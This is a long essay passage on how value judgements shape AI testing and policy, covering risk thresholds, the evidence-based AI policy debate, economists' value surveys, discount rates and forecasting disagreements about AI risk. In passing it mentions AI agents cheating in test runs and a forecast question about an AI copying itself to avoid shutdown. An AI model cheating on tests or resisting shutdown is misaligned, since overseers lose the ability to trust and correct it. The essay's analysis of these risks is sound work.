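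A tester can also publish scores without setting a threshold. For example, a company might report that four AI agents cheated in 0.5%, 4%, 8% and 50% of test runs. These figures show which agents cheat more often, but not what rate is tolerable. Suppose a customer's tasks resemble the tests. If relying on a cheating agent would be 99 times as bad for her as turning away an honest one, her limit is 1% and only the first agent meets it. If it would be nine times as bad, her limit is 10% and the first three all meet it. The testers can't tell her which limit to use without knowing what she wants the agent for.

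Even the way a tester combines repeated attempts can reflect a view about which errors matter. Suppose a model has a 95% chance of answering any question correctly. It will score about 95% if the tester asks each question once, but only about 77% if the tester asks each question five times and requires every answer to be right, assuming the attempts are independent. Someone who checks each answer may be satisfied with the first score, but the second matters more to someone who will leave the model to work alone.

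A cautious tester requires consistent success when she measures reliability, but counts a single success when she measures dangerous abilities. Suppose a model gives a usable answer to a question about weapons 10% of the time. Someone who asks 20 times has an 88% chance of getting at least one usable answer, if the attempts are independent. A test that required consistency would score this model close to zero and make it look harmless.

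### Who decides which risks are acceptable?

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, openly asks companies to make these judgements. The code is voluntary and helps companies show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety and security chapter covers the most advanced models. Companies that sign it must set out in advance how they will decide whether each serious risk is acceptable. They normally do this by defining measurable levels of risk, based at least partly on what a model can do, and explaining which levels they would accept and why. They must leave a safety margin for errors in their tests and for safeguards that may fail, and they may go ahead with a model only if they judge the risks acceptable.

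The code doesn't set one figure for acceptable risk that applies to every company. This has some advantages, since companies know their models best and a fixed number might soon be out of date. Companies also have to give reasons for the risk they accept, and regulators can challenge those reasons.

But a company doesn't bear all the harm its mistakes cause. Suppose again that releasing a dangerous model would mean a loss of 99 for society and holding back a safe one would mean a loss of 1. If the company would bear only 9 of the 99 but all of the 1, it would serve its own interests by releasing the model at any risk below 10%, while the limit for society is 1%. Its tests could be honest and its arithmetic correct, so a regulator who checked only the testing methods would not find the problem, which is that the company counted only its own losses.

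### The dispute over evidence-based AI policy

Governments also have to decide how much evidence to require before they regulate. In September 2024, during a debate over a California AI safety bill, Bommasani, Arora and colleagues argued in *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* that evidence of a risk should meet "a high evidentiary standard" before governments adopt "highly committal policy". They feared that major laws based on a poor understanding of the risks could do more harm than good. They wanted researchers to measure marginal risk, meaning the danger AI adds beyond that of existing tools such as search engines, and to draw up a plan setting out which policies should follow from which discoveries. People who disagree about how fast AI will advance could then agree in advance on what to do if a particular danger appeared.

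In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) replied that too high a standard of evidence leads governments to neglect some risks systematically. Some harms are easier to measure than others, companies choose what to disclose, and nobody can observe a disaster before it happens. The space shuttle Challenger flew nine successful missions before it exploded in 1986. This record was weak evidence of safety, since a shuttle with a 28% chance of disaster on each flight would still have about a 5% chance of completing nine in a row.

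Casper and colleagues also recall that tobacco and fossil fuel companies called for more research in order to delay regulation. They complain that five of the 17 people who signed the 2024 article had undisclosed industry ties. A later version noted that some authors had unlisted affiliations, without naming them. Readers had good reason to want that information, but the ties don't show that the argument for a high standard is wrong.

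Most usefully, Casper and colleagues distinguish two kinds of regulation in their reply. Substantive rules limit what companies can do with AI, for example by banning a use. Process rules govern how companies do it, such as by requiring them to register models, assess risks or report accidents. Casper and colleagues accept that weak evidence can be a reason to postpone substantive rules, but they think it is a reason to adopt process rules sooner, because these would produce the missing evidence. They list 15 goals for such rules.

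Inductive risk explains why a registration rule and a ban can require different standards of evidence. Suppose that ignoring a real danger would do 99 units of harm. A registration rule that prevented all of that harm, but did 1 unit of harm if the danger didn't exist, would be worth adopting if the chance of danger was above 1%. A ban that was equally effective, but did 99 units of harm if the danger didn't exist, would be worth adopting only if the chance was above 50%. Someone could therefore support registration and oppose the ban on the same evidence, with the same values.

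The two groups seem to disagree less than their papers' titles suggest. Bommasani and colleagues asked for a high standard only for highly committal policies. They supported more transparency and thought a registry of capable models might help, though they wanted more research on which models to include. Casper and colleagues would start with simple cut-offs, such as the cost of developing a model, because they consider the harm of catching the wrong company "practically negligible" compared with the risks from AI.

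That is also a value judgement, and its plausibility depends on how well the rules would work. If registration would prevent only a tenth of the loss, the chance of danger would have to exceed about 9% to justify the same cost. Critics also worry that process rules will lead to heavier ones. Casper and colleagues answer that this would happen only if the new evidence persuaded policymakers, and that a democracy should not need protection from information. Their answer is convincing if policymakers read the evidence well, but policymakers can make both kinds of error too. A company that expects them to overreact to every reported accident has some reason to fear a rule that only requires reporting.

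## Does stating values openly help to settle policy disputes?

Stating values openly can settle a dispute only if people disagree about values. Suppose a regulator and an AI company both want to prevent accidents, but only the regulator thinks a register of powerful models would help. Each already knows what the other wants, so they need a better prediction of whether the register would prevent accidents.

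In *The Methodology of Positive Economics* (1966), an essay first published in 1953, Milton Friedman judged that "disinterested citizens" in Western countries, especially the United States, disagreed about economic policy mainly because they predicted different effects. His example was the minimum wage. Both sides wanted everybody to earn a living wage, but supporters predicted that a legal minimum would reduce poverty, while opponents predicted that it would put enough people out of work to increase poverty. Friedman thought economists could in principle remove such disagreements by making better predictions, whereas differences in basic values were ones "about which men can ultimately only fight".

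Friedman presented this as a factual claim that evidence could overturn. He also mentioned that both experts and laymen are tempted to shape their factual conclusions to fit their values, which is a reason to doubt the claim. A dispute that looks factual can then stem from different values.

### Testing Friedman's claim on economists

*Economists' Views about Parameters, Values, and Policies* (Fuchs, Krueger and Poterba, 1998) reports a 1996 survey of specialists at 40 leading American research universities. Replies came from 65 labour economists and 69 public economists, who study taxes and government spending. They rated several policies from 0 (strongly oppose) to 100 (strongly favour) and estimated relevant quantities, such as how many teenagers would lose their jobs if the minimum wage rose by 10%. They also answered four questions about values, including how much income the government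 should redistribute and whether efficiency matters more than equality.

At least three-quarters of the economists took the same side on only one of 13 policy proposals, a higher petrol tax. Their values predicted their policy views much better than their factual estimates did. Among labour economists, the median correlation with policy views was 0.53 for values and 0.18 for estimates, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Among public economists, the figures were 0.35 and 0.13.

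The table shows how much of the variation in support for five policies each kind of answer could explain on its own.

| Policy | Factual estimates alone | Values alone |
|---|---|---|
| Raise the minimum wage | 2.5% | 51% |
| Raise the petrol tax | 0.5% | 21% |
| End affirmative action | 20% | 28% |
| Expand tax-favoured retirement accounts | 18% | 19% |
| Fund schools from state rather than local taxes | 24% | 11% |

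Friedman's own example, the minimum wage, doesn't support his claim that people disagree about policy mainly because they predict different effects. Fuchs and colleagues found that an economist's estimate of job losses did not help predict whether she supported a higher minimum wage once they accounted for her values. School funding fits his claim better, since economists who expected state funding to raise test scores were more likely to favour it.

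This is good evidence against Friedman, but it doesn't show that half of the disagreement about the minimum wage would remain if economists agreed on all the facts. The survey measured beliefs about teenagers' jobs, while Friedman's two sides disagreed about its effect on poverty. An economist might expect few job losses but think that most of the higher wages would go to teenagers from comfortable families, a belief the survey didn't measure. If economists who care less about equality are more likely to hold that belief, some of its influence would also be counted as the influence of their values.

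Answers to questions about values can also depend on factual beliefs. Someone may oppose redistribution because she thinks it does great damage to the economy. When Fuchs and colleagues asked economists about redistribution that caused no such damage, support rose by about 12 points among labour economists and 16 among public economists. The researchers considered the objection that their values questions measured general views about policy, but found it hard to devise a test that would settle the matter.

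Even if Friedman was right about the source of most disputes, it would not follow that economists need only improve their predictions. People would still have to choose their goals, as Badiei argues in *The Relationship Between Normative and Positive Economics in Keynes, Friedman and Popper*. Badiei also notes that Friedman often defended the market economy as a whole on openly normative grounds, holding that no ideal should rank above freedom.

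### Agreeing on a number without agreeing on values

The dispute between Stern and Nordhaus over climate policy looks like a good case for stating values, because it depended on a few parameters that anyone can write down. For *Discounting disentangled* (2018), Drupp, Freeman and colleagues contacted 627 researchers who had published on discounting and analysed 197 replies. The researchers gave their own figures for ρ, γ and future growth, then recommended a discount rate for public projects whose effects would last more than a century.

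The experts recommended discount rates from 0% to 10%, with a median of 2%. They also disagreed about the values behind these rates. Their most common figure for ρ, the rate for discounting future wellbeing itself, was zero, but some chose figures as high as 8%, and their figures for γ ranged from 0 to 5. Yet more than three-quarters found a discount rate of 2% acceptable, and 92% would accept some rate between 1% and 3%. A government could therefore adopt 2% with broad support from these experts, despite their disagreement about ρ and γ.

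Two experts who are both comfortable with discount rates between 1% and 3% could still support very different policies if one preferred 1% and the other 3%. Preventing $1 million of damage in 100 years is worth about $370,000 today at a 1% rate and about $52,000 at 3%.

The survey also gives a reason to doubt that experts can state their values in two numbers. When Drupp and colleagues put each expert's figures into Ramsey's formula, the results averaged about 3.5%, but the experts recommended an average rate of 2.3%. Judging by their comments, some experts wanted a lower rate because the future is uncertain, or because nature will become scarcer and therefore more valuable. Others had ideas about fairness between generations that the formula leaves out. A reader who knew only an expert's ρ and γ would often have misjudged the rate she recommended.

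The experts also disagreed about whether this was mainly a question of values. On average, they thought a government should give 62% of the weight to justice towards future generations and 38% to forecasts of market returns, and 80% thought both mattered. From their answers, Drupp and colleagues estimated that an expert who relied only on market returns would recommend a rate two percentage points higher than one who relied only on justice.

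### What people who disagree about AI disagree about

In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make better predictions, brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 who were not. The worried participants were all experts in the field, while most of the sceptics were superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of predicting world events. The institute's 2024 report, *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, describes how they spent eight weeks reading, forecasting and arguing with each other. At the start, the median worried participant put the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 25%, and the median sceptic at 0.10%. By the end the figures were 20% and 0.12%, and many participants said the arguments were not what had changed their minds.

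Both groups could summarise the other side's arguments well, so misunderstanding alone didn't explain their disagreement. They also looked for events that would change their minds by 2030. One of the best questions they found was whether independent testers would discover that an AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down. The organisers expected the answer to one of the top questions to close only about 5% of the gap between the groups.

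Some of the disagreement came from general habits of thought. The sceptics started by assuming that the world usually changes slowly. The worried group started from the fact that more intelligent species have often driven less intelligent ones extinct, and put more trust in theoretical arguments with several steps. These disagreements are about how to read evidence rather than what is good, but they can be as hard to settle as Friedman thought disputes over values were.

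The organisers asked for forecasts, not policies, so the exchange could not show how much the participants' values differed. Values would matter more if the higher forecast were right. In Jones's model of a permanent decision to adopt AI, where growth rises to 10% a year, someone with a γ of 2 should accept a risk of up to 4.9%, and someone with a γ just above 1 should accept up to 35%. Both should adopt the AI if the risk is the sceptics' 0.12%, and they would not need to discuss γ, but only the second should adopt it if the risk is 20%.

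The groups were also much closer about the distant future. The sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the worried participants a 40% chance, that AI would cause extinction, a large fall in population or very low wellbeing within the next thousand years. Their disagreement therefore looks enormous to someone who cares mainly about this century, but fairly small to someone who gives later centuries equal weight.

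In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2025) studied a wider range of disputes without bringing anyone together. They used several language models to extract 1,943 conclusions and their supporting arguments from interviews on Lex Fridman's podcast. Guests who disagreed about existential risk or jobs mostly made different forecasts or had different beliefs about causes. Values and definitions played a much larger part in disagreements about how AI affects human relationships. For example, figures from Eugenia Kuyda, who founded the AI companion company Replika, showed a fall in loneliness. The neuroscientist Andrew Huberman disputed whether comfort from an artificial partner is the kind of good that those figures are supposed to measure, but not the figures themselves.

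The guests left 43% of their value premises unstated, compared with 9% of their factual ones. This supports asking people to state their values, since listeners otherwise have to guess them. But the models had to infer the missing premises too, and, as Mongin described for analysts, several different values may fit what a speaker said. Having two people check the results for 30 speakers helps but doesn't remove this problem. The guests were also mostly discussing what AI would do, and people who agree about the risk to jobs can still disagree about whether the government should guarantee everyone a job.

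*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026), by Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, reports a survey on both economic forecasts and policy. The typical economist, AI company employee, policy researcher, superforecaster and member of the public all expected the American economy to grow by about 2.5% a year. Experts disagreed more about how highly capable AI would affect the economy than about how soon it would arrive. Among economists, 72% supported retraining workers, but only 37% supported a universal basic income and 14% a job guarantee. The public supported all three.

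Since the groups' typical forecasts were so similar, different expectations about growth can't explain much of this gap. Values might explain it, if the public cares more about security and economists more about cost. But economists may also expect a job guarantee to work badly. Asking both groups whether they would support a job guarantee that worked as intended would help separate these explanations, as the question about costless redistribution did in 1996.

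Forecasts of catastrophe depend more on the pace of progress. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), a survey from May and June 2026, experts estimated the chance that by 2100 AI would cause a disaster that killed more than a tenth of humanity within five years. The median estimate was 2% if AI progressed slowly until 2030 and 10% if it progressed rapidly. Two people can therefore give very different figures for the overall risk because one expects faster progress, and by 2030 they will know which of them was right about the pace.

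### How American guidance changed its values

Circular A-4, the White House Office of Management and Budget's instructions for cost-benefit analysis of major US federal regulations, shows what can happen when officials write value judgements down. The circular would probably cover a rule that required a year of testing before the release of any powerful AI model.

The 2003 version told agencies to calculate results with discount rates of both 3% and 7%. The 3% rate reflected what long-term government bonds had paid over the previous 30 years, and the 7% rate reflected the average pre-tax return on private investment. It also told agencies to add up costs and benefits without weighting them by income, and to describe separately who gained and who lost.

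In November 2023 the Biden administration replaced both rates with a main rate of 2%. It also allowed agencies to give more weight to poorer people's dollars and suggested a γ of 1.4. On 31 January 2025 President Trump ordered the Office of Management and Budget to revoke the 2023 version and bring back the 2003 one.

These changes can make a large difference. Preventing $1 million of damage 30 years from now is worth about $131,000 today at a discount rate of 7%, $412,000 at 3% and $552,000 at 2%. In the three-policy example, moving from a year of testing to immediate release produces a net gain of $400 when every dollar counts equally. With a γ of 1.4 and a dollar to the exposed person counting as 1, it produces a net loss of about $470. An agency that followed the 2023 version could have reported both totals, since the weights were optional.

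The change from 3% to 2% was partly factual. Bond returns had fallen since 2003, so officials who applied the old method to newer data would get a lower rate. Someone who already thought bond returns were the right guide could accept the lower rate without changing her values.

For income weights, by contrast, the 2023 version based its γ of 1.4 on studies of how people value extra income. Those studies can't settle how a government should weigh one person's loss against another's gain. Going back to unweighted dollars amounted to setting γ to 0, and the older version looks more neutral mainly because it doesn't state that number.

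Stating the weights explicitly didn't end the dispute, since the next administration rejected them, but it let everybody see what had changed. An analyst who has recorded each group's gains and losses can recalculate the total under either administration's rules in a few minutes. If the Biden administration had instead told agencies to "take proper account of fairness", nobody could say what difference the 2025 order made.

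### Scientific panels that don't recommend

International bodies on AI have mostly chosen Robbins's approach. The International AI Safety Report, which Yoshua Bengio chairs, summarises evidence on what general-purpose AI can do, its risks and how people might manage them, but leaves specific policy recommendations to governments. In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created a 40-member scientific panel on AI and asked it for an annual "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" report.

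The two bodies separate evidence from recommendation in almost the same way, but they cover different subjects. The UN panel must cover AI's opportunities as well as its risks, and the General Assembly excluded military uses from the panel's work. A government that read only the Safety Report would learn more about what could go wrong than about what it might lose by waiting. Both bodies could therefore state every fact correctly, keep their reports "non-prescriptive", and still leave their readers with different impressions of whether to slow down.

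A panel that recommends nothing can also describe other people's values wrongly. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which follows a similar rule, wrote in 2014 that there was "a broad consensus" for discounting future wellbeing at a rate of zero or close to it. Drupp and colleagues could not confirm this, as only 38% of their experts chose a rate of 0.1% or less, and the average was 1.1%. Whether experts share a value is a factual question, and a panel should check it as carefully as any other.

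### Between the stated value and the measurement

Readers who are told that a report will rank AI policies by people's wellbeing still don't know what the analyst will measure. Baujard argues that choosing what to measure can change the values in an evaluation, even when the analyst has been completely open about the aim.

Many economists treat measurement as a technical matter that adds no values. Baujard contrasts this with three other views, including those of Jeremy Bentham and of Daniel Hausman and Michael McPherson. Bentham thought pleasure and pain were what mattered, but he was willing to use money as a stand-in because he knew they were hard to measure and easy to misreport. Hausman and McPherson think people's preferences are not the same as their wellbeing, but can be good evidence of it when people are well informed and thinking of their own interests. An analyst who follows Hausman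 and McPherson has to decide whether a lonely customer's choice of an AI companion meets those conditions.

The third view, Baujard's own addition, is more pessimistic. Even if satisfying people's preferences were the right aim, analysts can observe only the choices that people actually face. Suppose 56% of people choose cars over buses and 52% choose taxis over the metro. Baujard calculated that, if all possible patterns of preference are equally common, there is only a 4.55% chance that most people would rather have cars and taxis than buses and a metro.

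A smaller example shows how this can happen. Suppose six people out of ten prefer an AI to a human at their bank, and six prefer an AI at their doctor's surgery, but only two prefer an AI at both. Of the other eight, four want an AI only at the bank and four want one only at the surgery. If each of these eight cares most about the place where she wants a human, all eight would rather have humans in both places than AI in both. An analyst who tried to satisfy people's preferences by studying the bank and the surgery separately would recommend AI for both, which would leave eight of the ten people unhappy.

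The choice of measure could matter a lot for powerful AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* includes a forecast that life expectancy would rise by 10 years in a world of rapid progress. If the title proves right, two analysts could both truthfully say that they value wellbeing, but the one who measures it by income or years of life will report large gains, while the one who measures it by how happy people say they are will report very little improvement.

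One way to keep such choices visible is to have some people establish the facts and others evaluate them. In *Separating facts and evaluation* (2023), Ryan Jenkins and colleagues proposed this for machine learning, in a project with the safety-testing company Underwriters Laboratories. Under their method, investigators first establish the facts about a particular use of a system. Others then evaluate its effects by the goals and values of the field where it is used, such as journalism or criminal justice. For example, investigators might find that a program for summarising court hearings makes a serious mistake in 2% of cases. A newspaper whose editors check every summary might accept that rate, but a judge who relied on the summaries should not.

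Separating investigation from evaluation lets people with different values use the same findings, and makes it harder for an evaluator to adjust the facts to suit her verdict. But investigators still need to know what to look for. If nobody tells the investigators that defendants care about how a summary portrays them, the investigators may count wrong dates and names and never check the summary's tone. Evaluators therefore have to help choose the questions before the investigation starts, and should be able to ask for further investigation.

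### Does disclosure cost trust?

Weber preferred openly passionate professors because their students could allow for the passion. In *Values in environmental research* (2017), Kevin Elliott and colleagues ran two online experiments to test whether people do this. Participants read about an imaginary scientist who studied bisphenol A, a chemical in some plastics. In one experiment the scientist assessed the evidence on its health effects, and in the other the scientist recommended a policy. Some participants read a version in which the scientist acknowledged personal values, and others read one without that acknowledgement.

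The results suggested that acknowledging values can make a scientist less credible, but the effect depended on whether the reader shared the scientist's values and whether the scientist's conclusion seemed to go against them. The second factor makes sense, because a scientist who puts public health first and still finds a chemical harmless has probably not let her values decide the answer.

If readers mainly trust scientists who share their values, disclosure could make a dispute worse, with each side accepting the facts from its own experts. That is hardly a reason to conceal values, because a scientist who does so may gain trust she doesn't deserve, and may lose much more if her readers find out later. The angry reaction to undisclosed industry ties in the debate over evidence-based AI policy shows how this can happen.

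An analyst can also state the values in a calculation without discussing her own. She can write, "This total uses a γ of 1; here is the result for 0 and 2." This gives readers what they need to check the answer without inviting them to judge her character. Elliott and colleagues tested how people react when a scientist discloses personal values, so their results are only weak evidence of how people would react to this kind of statement.

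### Who should supply the values?

Officials are a convenient source of values, since they understand the calculations and can apply one standard to many policies. In practice, officials often turn to outside experts, whose values may be unusual. In the 1996 survey, 56% of the labour economists were Democrats and 14% were Republicans, as were 57% and 18% of the public economists. A γ based on these economists' opinions would have reflected their values, however well they understood economics.

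Elected politicians have a better claim to decide how much a poor person's dollar should count, because voters can remove them. On this view, it was acceptable in principle for American guidance to change after an election, as long as both administrations presented their weights as political choices. Legislators may prefer to leave a word such as "safe" undefined, but an analyst can still ask them about consequences. Legislators who won't choose between a γ of 0 and a γ of 1 may be willing to say whether they want the year of testing once they know that, without it, each person in the poorest group would lose $600.

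Members of citizens' panels have more time than voters to consider an issue, and less reason than politicians to be vague. In 2019 and 2020 France brought together 150 people, chosen largely by lot, to propose ways of cutting greenhouse gas emissions fairly. They made 149 proposals. President Macron rejected three of them at once, and the government and parliament later weakened or dropped many others. A panel can say what informed citizens would want, but it depends on others to turn its proposals into law.

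A panel on AI would also need help with the facts. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 survey, the median expert gave a 62% chance that by 2050 AI would cause an event that killed at least 50 people or did $100 billion of damage, while the median member of the public gave 35%. If a panel accepts more risk than experts would, the reason may be its values or its lower estimate of the danger. The organisers could find out which by asking the panel what it would choose at several levels of risk before telling it the experts' estimate.

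AI companies now make many of the value judgements, because they have to decide whether to release a model before any legislature or panel has told them how much risk is acceptable. They should at least publish the standard they use, so that others can object to it. But publishing a standard doesn't give a company the right to impose it on people who never agreed to bear the risk. Anthropic explained why it was delaying its model, and Lifland could criticise the decision in public the next day, but the company would have been just as free not to delay.

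National governments have a similar problem on a larger scale. A legislature can represent the early users, the workers and the people exposed to fraud in its own country. But if a model could cause a disaster anywhere, most of the people at risk can't vote in that country, and those not yet born can't vote at all. The legislature can choose to count their interests, and an analyst can show it what difference that would make, but people without a vote can't remove legislators who ignore them.
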